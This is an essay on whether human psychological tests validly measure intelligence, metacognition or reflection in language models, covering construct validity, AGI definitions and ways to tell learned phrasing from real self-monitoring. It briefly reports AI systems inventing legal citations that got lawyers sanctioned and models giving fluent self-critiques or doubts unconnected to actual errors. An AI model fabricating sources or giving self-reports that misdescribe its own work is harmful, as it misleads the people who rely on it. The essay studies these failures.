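# Do psychological tests measure general intelligence or reflection in AI systems?

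## What cognitive tests measure in people

A cognitive test is a fixed set of tasks, such as repeating a string of digits or continuing a number series, that psychologists use to estimate a mental ability they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or working memory. In recent years researchers have given these tests to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a text one fragment at a time. The researchers often report the scores under the names psychologists use for people, such as intelligence, reflection or metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own thinking). Most of the methods for checking whether the scores measure those qualities in a model date from the second half of the twentieth century, when psychologists developed them for human test-takers.

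A language model working on a mathematics problem can reach an answer, write "wait, that is wrong", rework the problem and end with a different answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known trace of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It came from R1-Zero, a model the company had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The task was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. R1-Zero squared both sides twice and arrived at a fourth-degree polynomial. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over.

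Readers can observe only the text, in which one line of work stops, a phrase of doubt follows, and another line of work begins. It is an inference that something in the model registered a fault and that this caused the restart. In DeepSeek's example, that inference is weaker than it looks, because the polynomial is correct and the second attempt opens with the same squaring step as the first. DeepSeek left out the lines between the polynomial and the phrase of doubt and printed no final answer, so a reader cannot tell whether there was any mistake to catch.

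Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, measured how closely the word "wait" tracks mistakes in OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training. They took partly worked mathematics problems, made a copy of each with one planted arithmetic error, and had the model continue both versions. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with a planted error and 25.4% of those without one. The word therefore carries some information about errors, but it also often appears when there is no error. If one step in ten contained an error, these rates would mean that about three in four "waits" followed a correct step.

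Models more often pick up the word "wait" from training text than by discovering the value of checking during reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues looked at 18 reinforcement learning runs that began from models which hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 such models started using it after training on reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards its final answer. DeepSeek's model fits this pattern. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found "Aha" and "wait" in the output of its base model, before any reinforcement learning. Changes of course also don't necessarily help. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found them in about 6% of more than a million traces,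 typically alongside lower accuracy. The models studied were small by current standards, and hard problems could produce both the change of course and the wrong answer.

### How a test earns its interpretation

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of that attribute. An employer can check whether a block-sorting test identifies good workers by comparing scores with output, without establishing construct validity. Intelligence and anxiety have no comparable direct measure, so psychologists have to rely on indirect evidence.

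A test must first be reliable, meaning that it gives about the same result when someone retakes it or takes an equivalent version. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies this requirement to language models, where checking it means running the same prompt again and rewording it without changing its meaning. Lin cites an experiment that gave GPT-4, now an old model, false-belief stories, in which the test-taker must work out what a character with outdated information believes. On one version, GPT-4 fell from 97.5% correct to zero when the story put an object "on" a box instead of "in" it, so the first score did not reflect a stable grasp of other people's beliefs.

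A test can give reliable scores and still measure the wrong thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two measurements of an attribute made by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measurements made by methods as different as possible. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of predictions that link it to other constructs and to observable things. The tester states what the score should and should not correlate with, and then collects data.

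In their invented example, a test X correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could just as easily measure academic ambition. Suppose that X also correlates at .68 with an established anxiety scale and at .45 with how tense the students' friends think they are. X then agrees with other measures of anxiety. If X also has almost no relation with social class or career aims, that rules out ambition, which should correlate with both.

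Some tests fail this second check because they correlate too strongly with measures of other things. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test was meant to measure a skill distinct from ordinary mental ability, but it appeared to measure verbal ability indirectly. In data that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike published in 1936, and that Campbell and Fiske rearranged, three of its parts correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Its sense-of-humour part correlated at .48 with prose comprehension from a general test of mental alertness, and its part on recognising mental states correlated at .47 with vocabulary.

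Further evidence about what a test measures comes from whether its scores predict outcomes outside the test. One scale in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, was built from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores later predicted dropping out of high school, and Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. Cronbach and Meehl count the hunter result as evidence, even though the attribute isn't defined as carelessness with a rifle, because clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted it.

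Test scores can also correlate because the tests use the same method, even when they measure different traits. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of the agreement between the two sets of ratings came from the shared rating method. The same problem could affect tests of language models, because researchers usually give a model a battery of tests by one method, with text as both input and output.

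Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validation, they say, should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores, not how tests correlate with each other. They set this stricter standard because a network of predictions can fit more than one attribute, particularly in psychology, where the networks are loose. For example, many attributes are associated with good school marks and a large vocabulary.

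Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the causal demand of Borsboom and colleagues is too strict for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and research into models' internal workings has so far traced mostly narrow mechanisms, such as those for addition. Networks of predictions are easier to build for models than for people, since one model can take any number of tests. This argument seems fair for a broad ability such as reasoning. It is weaker for self-monitoring, because the claim there is causal, namely that information about an error leads to its correction. A network would show whether writing "wait" correlates with wrong steps and later corrections. Meeting the causal demand would require finding the error signal and showing that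 altering it changes what the model does next.

The human correlations above all describe differences between people. A correlation between vocabulary and comprehension across a group of test-takers doesn't show how any one of them understands a sentence, and it may not apply to test-takers from outside the group. Before anyone compares a model's scores with people's, Lin therefore requires evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to its construct in the same way in both groups.

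### Monitoring and control

The theory used to make predictions about metacognition comes largely from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990). *Metamemory* divides thinking into two levels. Reading, remembering and calculating happen at the object level, while the meta-level holds a running model of that activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow of instructions back to the object level to start, continue or stop an activity. Koriat (2007) gives the example of a student preparing for an exam. Reading and memorising happen at the object level, judging that chapter four has not been learned is monitoring, and deciding to reread it is control.

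Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. A student who routinely reads every chapter twice exercises control without monitoring. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring without control to a time traveller who can watch history but not change it. The distinction matters for the opening case because a model that wrote "wait" at random and then redid its last step would sometimes fix a mistake without using any information about the mistake.

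People monitor themselves rather badly. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, participants were asked to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled 49%. Their poor judgement still determined when they stopped studying. Nelson and Narens conclude that psychologists should treat people's reports about their own minds as behaviour to explain, much as an optician charts the distortions in a telescope's image. They also found that three kinds of judgement do not correlate highly with one another: how easy an item will be to learn, how well it has been learned, and whether a person knows an answer they cannot currently recall. Human metacognition may well be several abilities, in which case a single "metacognition score" for a model would need a good deal of justification.

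### Reflection

"Reflection" is a looser word than "metacognition", and studies of AI systems use it for at least three things.

Reflection can mean overriding a tempting first answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with attractive wrong answers, is meant to measure this in people. Its score depends only on the final answers, so someone who does the right arithmetic from the start, without feeling the temptation, scores as well as someone who resists it.

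It can also mean revising one's beliefs about the environment. A driver who finds the usual road closed and takes another has changed a belief about roads, but may not have examined any reasoning. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), includes a related idea called "meta-reflection", in which a model maintains its performance by changing strategy when the task's constraints change and the old strategy would fail. Fleig-Goldstein, who proposed the term, wants observable signs of the change as evidence.

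Reflection can also mean monitoring one's own thinking, as in Nelson and Narens's framework. A student who writes "probably wrong" beside an answer but cannot improve it has monitored their thinking well without overriding the answer.

Liu and colleagues note that AI researchers often apply the word "metacognition" to any revision of a model's output, which matches the psychologists' concept only loosely. A model's answer can change in three ways. The model may have revised a belief about the problem because the user supplied a new fact, it may have overridden an obvious first answer, or it may have responded to a sign that its own work had gone wrong. Only the third is self-monitoring, and the finished text may look the same in each case.

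### How a language model takes a test

A language model takes a test through a prompt rather than with a booklet and pencil. The prompt is text supplied by a researcher, containing instructions, the test item and sometimes a few solved examples. From this text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling program picks a token, partly by chance, and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats on the longer text until the answer is complete, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

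The settings of that program matter more than a psychologist might expect. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly the sampling favours the most likely tokens. In experiments by Kou and colleagues, the final version of OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about 12 times per thousand tokens at a temperature of 1.0, and the same model wrote it 76 times per thousand at 0.6. The prompt also affects the rate, which was 17 per thousand on a set of school arithmetic problems and 0.22 on a broad academic exam with the official solved examples in the prompt. Anyone who counts words like "wait" to measure doubt has to explain these differences.

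Many current models write a reasoning trace before the answer. DeepSeek instructed R1-Zero to give its reasoning first and its answer second, each between its own markers. Training scored only the correctness of the final answer and the format, so the model could write "wait" without having a reason to. A tester who marks only final answers also leaves the reasoning unchecked. Psychologists have long recommended looking at the work as well. Cronbach and Meehl describe a supposed test of mathematical competence on which students often go wrong by misreading the question, so a low score may reflect poor reading rather than poor mathematics. Reasoning traces seem ideal for this kind of inspection, but they are also a product of training, and the caution that Nelson and Narens apply to people's reports applies to them too.

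The model computes each new token from the prompt, its own trace so far, and any previous turns of the conversation, up to a length limit. This can change what a task requires. A person who repeats a string of digits has to hold them in memory, but for a model the digits are still in the prompt, so the task is closer to copying. If a researcher gives twenty items in one conversation, the answers to the first nineteen are part of the input for the last, and an error or a phrase from an earlier answer can carry over. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids this, but it also removes anything the model might have learned from earlier items, as people do during a test.

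A model's training text may contain the test items or their solutions, which researchers call contamination. Popular psychological tests are especially exposed because textbooks, papers and websites have reprinted and explained them for decades. The closest equivalent in human testing is coaching. Cronbach and Meehl adopt a distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen: a test remains a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, but it is a poor measure if coaching raises only the score. By the same reasoning, researchers could check whether a model's success on a familiar item extends to new items that need the same ability. Reflective text raises a similar concern even when every item is new, because a model can learn from its training data how corrections read, just as it can learn the answer to a well-known puzzle.

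### What a score might support

If a model answers 90% of the items on a cognitive test correctly, the most modest claim is that it succeeds on items of this kind, under this prompt and these settings. Researchers can establish this claim with repeated runs, rewordings and newly written items, and it is enough for many practical purposes.

Anyone who says that the score shows general intelligence is predicting how the model will do on tasks quite unlike the test. In people, such predictions rely on the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across many tests. Freiesleben warns that readers make these predictions unprompted. They interpret a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a person, and assume that the model has related abilities too. With a model, researchers have to test whether those abilities are present.

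A high test score is very little evidence of self-monitoring, which concerns how an answer is produced. A pocket calculator gets its sums right without monitoring anything, while a weak student who can point to every answer that was a guess monitors well. Stronger evidence would be that a model's doubts occur on its wrong answers and not its right ones, and that its corrections stop when researchers remove whatever causes the doubts.

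## Three views on giving human tests to AI systems

Few researchers dispute that a model's score on a human test shows how well it handles items of that kind. They disagree about whether the score shows anything broader. Research groups at Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety, among others, hold that psychologists have described human intelligence well enough for researchers to use the description as a checklist for machines. Critics who work on measurement theory argue that the scores lose their meaning when the test-taker is not a person. The philosopher Freiesleben takes a middle position and would keep a human test if researchers validate it again on models.

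### Human intelligence as a checklist

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, classifies mental abilities into three levels. It draws on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that account for the correlations among many tests. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule in a series. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as working memory and processing speed, and the top level is the general factor. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow this structure.

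In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly human breadth, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They reason that people are the only known example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent decades building tests that isolate separate abilities in people. Testing a machine's abilities one by one should expose gaps that a single hard exam would hide, since a model can often use its strengths to pass an exam. Kevin McGrew, who merged Carroll's model with the theory of Cattell and Horn, is a co-author.

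The definition has ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the domains with McGrew's list of sixteen broad abilities and notes that six are missing, mostly those involving movement or senses such as smell and touch. Hendrycks and his co-authors left these out on purpose to measure a mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

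| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
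| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics and 28 of the other 70, for a total of 57%. The total is a sum of points, not a percentile, so it does not mean GPT-5 did better than 57% of adults.

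Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they supply no fixed set of items. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed items makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exam, and they also advise graders to rephrase familiar questions. But it also makes the scores less reliable, because two graders may well give the same model different totals.

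In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, although much stronger models were available. Adam Khoja, another co-author, expected the score to rise quickly. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that AI was already about halfway to AGI and that the rest would take mostly ordinary research and engineering. They forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

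Some newer evidence covers single domains. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, including results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player must work out the goal and the rules. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Hendrycks and his co-authors place the ARC-AGI tests under on-the-spot reasoning, so GPT-5's score of 7 out of 10 in that domain probably understates what models can now do. Nobody had tested GPT-6 Astra on some of the other dimensions researchers have proposed, and there is still no full profile of a current model.

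### What a total hides

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that giving every domain the same weight is a choice. If knowledge, language and mathematics together carried half the weight instead of 30%, GPT-5 would score 68% rather than 57%.

Adding up the domain scores is a bigger problem, because a strength in one domain can then make up for any weakness in another. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, but a total doesn't reflect that limit. In their example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

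*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different total. In people, it argues, a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs the person as a whole, so a measure of general intelligence should penalise imbalance. It replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here each s is the share of points a model earned in one domain, and p sets how far a strong domain can compensate for a weak one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. At p = ½ the same ten scores give 49%. As p approaches 0 the result falls to 0, because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. The proposed measure combines the results for a range of p values. A forum post on the proposal, *Coherence based measure of AGI*, puts GPT-5 at about 24% and gives its ordinary average as 58%.

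GPT-5's scores of 57% and 24% differ only in how much strengths can offset weaknesses, and the right amount depends on what the score is for. A buyer who needs help with calculus can ignore the empty memory row, but someone hiring a replacement for an office worker can't.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind share the aim, but argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that earlier efforts, including the CHC-based definition, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They use experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, as well as correlations among tests, to derive eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and holding back an impulse. They also include problem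 solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic faculties, for a total of ten.

Their protocol has three stages. Researchers first give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that no model can have trained on them. An independent party should audit the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same access to tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, because many real tasks require abilities that people develop fully only as adults and often through schooling. Finally, researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

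A profile avoids the trouble with totals but needs careful reading. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would themselves be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be, and the share would reach one half only if all ten were perfectly correlated.

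So far the framework is a plan, and its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest for tests of these abilities in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

The framework's most important choice is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Machines may reach the same results by methods that no brain uses, and a test that required human methods would penalise them for being built differently. For example, short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain, so Burnell's team looks only at how well a system keeps track of information over time.

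Both groups are optimistic, but they disagree about whether workarounds should count. Engineers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by putting a whole project's files into its prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Under DeepMind's rule, a workaround counts as memory if it works. The score then belongs to the whole system, including the software around the model, which can greatly affect the result. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with standard software and 99.9% with software that carried its reasoning state over from one request to the next. DeepMind's researchers admit that the rule has awkward results, since a system that looks up a historical date on the internet has shown that it can search but not that it remembers.

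### A pulse reading from a robot

In *Position*, a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) describe the "ontological error" of treating a number from an instrument built for people as a measurement of the same trait in something that is not a person. Their example is a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead, because a robot has no pulse.

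Their argument begins with how psychologists make a test. For a personality questionnaire, they choose traits, write items that should reflect them, and collect answers from a sample of the people the test is meant for. They keep the items whose answers vary together in the way the theory predicts. The meaning of a score depends on this calibration. If a high score indicates open-mindedness, it does so because of how answers varied in the sample, which might be English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.

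A language model does not come from that population, so the link between the items and the trait may not hold for it. The link can also fail among people, which is why nobody uses the SAT, an American college admissions test, to assess small children.

The trait itself may not apply to models either. Psychologists define personality through differences in how people think, feel and behave, and human bodies and social lives shape those differences. If models differ from one another in other ways, a human trait is the wrong thing to measure, however good the test items are. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a model's score supports no claim about a human trait until someone has shown that the trait makes sense for models and that the items measure it in them. They place the burden of proof on whoever claims the trait, and they don't claim that models lack personality, which they think nobody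 can prove.

To illustrate, they gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. On one item, respondents rate how inventive they are. Open-mindedness, one of the five personality dimensions, accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers to this item among 470 people, but about 6% across the GPT-4 runs. None of the other four dimensions accounted for more of the variation in GPT-4's answers. They had to drop 18 items because the model's answer never varied.

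This evidence is weaker than it appears because the 470 people differed from one another, while the 100 runs came from one model and differed only because of random sampling and the earlier answers in the conversation. A single person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they did it because nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be.

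They are more convincing about the common shortcut of comparing a model's average personality scores with human averages and treating a match as a sign of human-like personality. On a five-point scale, human averages lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. Questionnaires also include reversed items, so a model that answers "agree a little" both to being talkative and to being quiet gets a 4 and a 2 for sociability, which average to 3. A model could therefore score close to human averages while ignoring the content of every question.

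The robot example fits personality better than reasoning. The number on the monitor corresponds to nothing in the robot, whereas a model that correctly continues a new number series has solved the problem, whatever the model is made of. But the argument does show that we can't assume the model also has everything that usually goes with this ability in a person. Sühr and colleagues worry about this assumption in the case of bar exams, which lawyers have to pass before they can practise. A person who passes has usually also learned not to invent precedents. News that a model had passed a bar exam encouraged people to trust it with legal work. Sühr and colleagues point to three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

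Some researchers want tests designed for AI instead of human tests. They would look for the dimensions along which models differ, which might exclude human traits such as anxiety and include traits with no human counterpart. They would have to decide whether a model counts as an individual or a population, and which models to sample. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from the same few base models. These researchers would have one advantage over psychologists because they can experiment on the test-taker by reordering the answer options, controlling the training data, or giving every model the same practice before the test.

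Sühr and colleagues have no finished instrument of this kind, and building one could take a long time. Psychologists began proposing in 1974 that working memory is more than short-term memory, and they were still testing the distinction 25 years later. New AI models appear much faster than that. Until better instruments exist, Sühr's group accepts that researchers will keep using benchmarks to rank models, as long as nobody treats the rankings as a measure of intelligence.

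### Keeping the test and validating it again

Freiesleben agrees that a test that is valid for humans is not automatically valid for models. Established intelligence tests can guide the design of new ones, but their validity depends partly on who takes them, and the answers may have been in a model's training data. The remedy is to validate the tests again, after deciding what validity means for a model.

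A firm might want to use a model that scored 90% on a number-series test to fill in tax forms. Under the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues, the firm would need evidence that an attribute of reasoning in the model produced the score. Under the inferential account of the educational psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from the score. The firm would need evidence that models with high scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms, and would have to consider the consequences of the mistakes they do make. Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account relies on a network of predictions. For instance, the score should rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests and on working memory, and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

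Freiesleben prefers the network account, finding the causal account too demanding and the inferential account little help in working out what reasoning is. The inferential account also makes validity depend on so many considerations, including the ethics of using the score, that it is hard to tell when anyone has established it. The network account can still define the construct while the inferential account governs its use. That division seems sensible. The firm could choose its model on evidence about tax forms alone, and would need a theory of reasoning only to predict how the model will do on work it has not yet tried.

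Freiesleben proposes designing evaluations around constructs instead of tasks. AI researchers often start with puzzles and name the benchmark after a broad ability. The puzzles may cover only part of that ability, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. Under his approach, a researcher would write down the network before writing any items. The network for reasoning would include the narrow tasks that make up the ability, such as continuing a series, judging a syllogism and planning several steps ahead, along with the other abilities that should or should not correlate with it.

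The researcher would then build a separate test for each narrow task and check that its items are representative and new to the models. The researcher would also check that the test's scores agree with those from an independently built test of the same task, and that they predict any outcome people will use them to predict. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the scores on these tests. Finally, the researcher would compute the correlations across many models and compare them with the network.

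Freiesleben would take the first version of the network from CHC theory, even though it describes people. Readers already take "reasoning" in its human sense, so a human theory keeps the technical meaning close to the one they assume. The network for models may end up different.

When the data contradict the network, either the test or the theory could be wrong. One of Freiesleben's examples is a model that scores very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, two abilities that go together in people. Researchers should question the test first, because they have only begun to validate tests for AI carefully. Changing the network instead would change what "reasoning" means.

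However, the example does not quite show a conflict, because CHC theory predicts a correlation across test-takers. Models that do better at reasoning may also do better at working memory, even if every model is worse at working memory than at reasoning. Researchers could also keep defending a favoured interpretation by blaming one test after another. They could limit this risk by saying in advance which correlations would make them give up the name "reasoning".

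In practice, the views of Freiesleben and of Sühr and colleagues are closer than the call to stop using human tests suggests. Like Freiesleben, Sühr's group wants networks of predictions, and it would accept a human construct for models given substantial evidence that the construct applies to them. The main difference is that Freiesleben starts from a theory of people and corrects it, while Sühr's group would start from how models vary.

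### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about the general factor, which in people is inferred from correlations between different abilities. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't require such correlations, since points for ten abilities can be added up even if the abilities are unrelated. DeepMind's framework has no total score. Freiesleben takes the factor to stand for an expected pattern of correlations, which researchers can use without assuming that the test-taker has a thing inside it called general intelligence. Several researchers have found a pattern across language models similar to the one in people, but Sühr and colleagues suspect that it may reflect little more than model size and the amount of training data.

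Another disagreement is whether human norms apply to AI systems. All sides can accept that a model answered more items correctly than 80% of a human sample, because this describes only its performance on those items. But DeepMind's profiles label scores by faculty, so a reader will take the 80th percentile in reasoning to mean that the model reasons better than most people. Sühr and colleagues would accept this interpretation only after someone had shown that the items measure the same ability in humans and models. Burnell and colleagues accept that a test may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, but they list this among the sources of uncertainty around a score. Sühr and colleagues consider it a reason not to report the score under that faculty's name at all.

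The remaining dispute is whether behaviour alone can show reflection. Hendrycks and colleagues do not include metacognition among their ten domains. Their closest test is a set of questions that can lead a model to invent facts, such as one about how Napoleon won his South African campaign. Napoleon never fought there. A model can pass either by recalling that fact or by detecting that it has no information about such a campaign, but only the second involves self-monitoring.

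*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a model to perform when prompted. This matters especially for reflection. In *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user describes a model that made a change and then, when the user asked whether the change had been a good idea, answered in effect "absolutely not". A test that asked the model this question would have credited it with good judgement, even though the model showed no sign of using that judgement when it made the change.

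Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, which fits badly with their rule of ignoring how a system works. They define it as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them, and that definition describes how a system works. They make a similar exception for reasoning, saying that automatic pattern matching typically would not count. One model might track its own errors while another has only learned which kinds of questions models tend to get wrong. Both could express doubt about the same answers and earn the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would need the kind of experiment that Sühr and colleagues recommend, where they change something about the model or its input and see whether the doubt changes too.

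## Three explanations of reflective behaviour and what each predicts

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24, writes 406, adds "wait, that is wrong" and ends with the correct answer, 408. At least three different things could have produced the correction.

Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 406, then expresses doubt and corrects the answer to 408. One explanation is learned phrasing. The model writes words of doubt where they usually occur in its training text, for example after a calculation, whether or not there is an error. It then recalculates and happens to get the right answer. A second explanation is rereading, in which the model checks its written answer as any competent reader could. Since 7 × 4 is 28, the product must end in 8, so 406 is wrong. The third is self-monitoring, in which the model uses information from its own processing that a reader lacks. The model may have given 408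 almost the same probability as 406 before the sampling program picked 406. The text shows only the number picked, but traces of the near-tie can remain in the model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes an input), which affect what it writes next.

In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the psychologist Robert Hampton makes a similar distinction between public and private mechanisms. If you are a psychologist and a friend asks whether you can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes without searching your memory. Your friend could have predicted that just as well, because your expertise is public. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, and you are better placed than anyone else to judge whether you can.

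A model might do all three things on different occasions, so the question is which explanation fits a given case. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a case that looks like learned phrasing. Six models tried to pick out the answer a teenager had written, then were told the right answer and explained their errors. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, apparently about its own reasoning, yet its choices also showed that bias most strongly. Each session started afresh, so the model had no chance to apply the lesson, but its fluent diagnosis still did not indicate good judgement.

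### Six tests

| Test | Learned phrasing | Rereading | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt after right and wrong answers | Equally common after both, for questions of the same kind | More common after wrong answers with visible faults | More common after wrong answers, including some whose faults a reader can't see |
| Repair of the fault named | The change often misses the fault, or there was none | The model repairs faults it could find in anyone's work | The model points to the right place but may lack the skill to repair it |
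| Own answer against the same answer attributed to someone else | Doubt depends on whose mistakes people usually correct in the training text | No difference | The model judges its own work better than an equally able outsider; a false label gives no such advantage |
| Transfer to unfamiliar tasks | The words carry over, but their link with errors weakens | Doubt tracks errors wherever the model can check an answer | Doubt tracks errors wherever the internal signal does, even if checking is hard |
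| Removal of the reflective text | Accuracy stays the same | Corrections disappear if the checking took place in that text | Corrections may disappear, but other signs of doubt, such as low confidence, remain |
| Alteration of internal states | There is no error signal to alter | Doubt changes only if the model now reads the answer differently | Altering the error signal changes the doubt while the answer stays the same |

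For the top row, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it expresses doubt after 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, it doubts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A doubted answer is then wrong 20% of the time, exactly as often as any other answer, so the doubt carries no information. Now suppose it doubts 5% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which makes 4 right and 12 wrong. A doubted answer is wrong 75% of the time, and an answer without doubt only about 10% of the time. The ratio of the two rates determines how much a reader can learn:

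odds of error after doubt = odds of error before × (rate of doubt after wrong answers / rate of doubt after right answers)

The ratio is 1 in the first case and 12 in the second. A ratio of 12 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 3 to 1.

Even a ratio of 12 doesn't rule out every kind of learned phrasing. Words of doubt may be common after long problems, which also produce more errors. Researchers can control for this by asking each question many times and comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question. Kou and colleagues made a similar comparison with their planted errors, and "wait" was much more common in the faulty copies. Learned phrasing that doesn't depend on errors can't explain that difference. But any reader can see a planted arithmetic error, so either rereading or self-monitoring could explain the result.

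Counting only successful repairs can mislead too. If a model gets 70% of answers right on each independent attempt and redoes every problem regardless of its first answer, it will fix 70% of its wrong answers but spoil 30% of its right ones, so its accuracy will stay at 70%. Researchers therefore need to count changes in both directions and check whether the model changed the step it flagged. Under self-monitoring, a model might identify that step correctly and still fail to fix it.

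### Whose answer is it?

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models the same proposed answers, labelled as either the model's own or another assistant's. Across 40 model versions, reliability ratings were 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the answers were labelled as the model's own. In a separate task, all 34 versions they could compare corrected every wrong answer under both labels.

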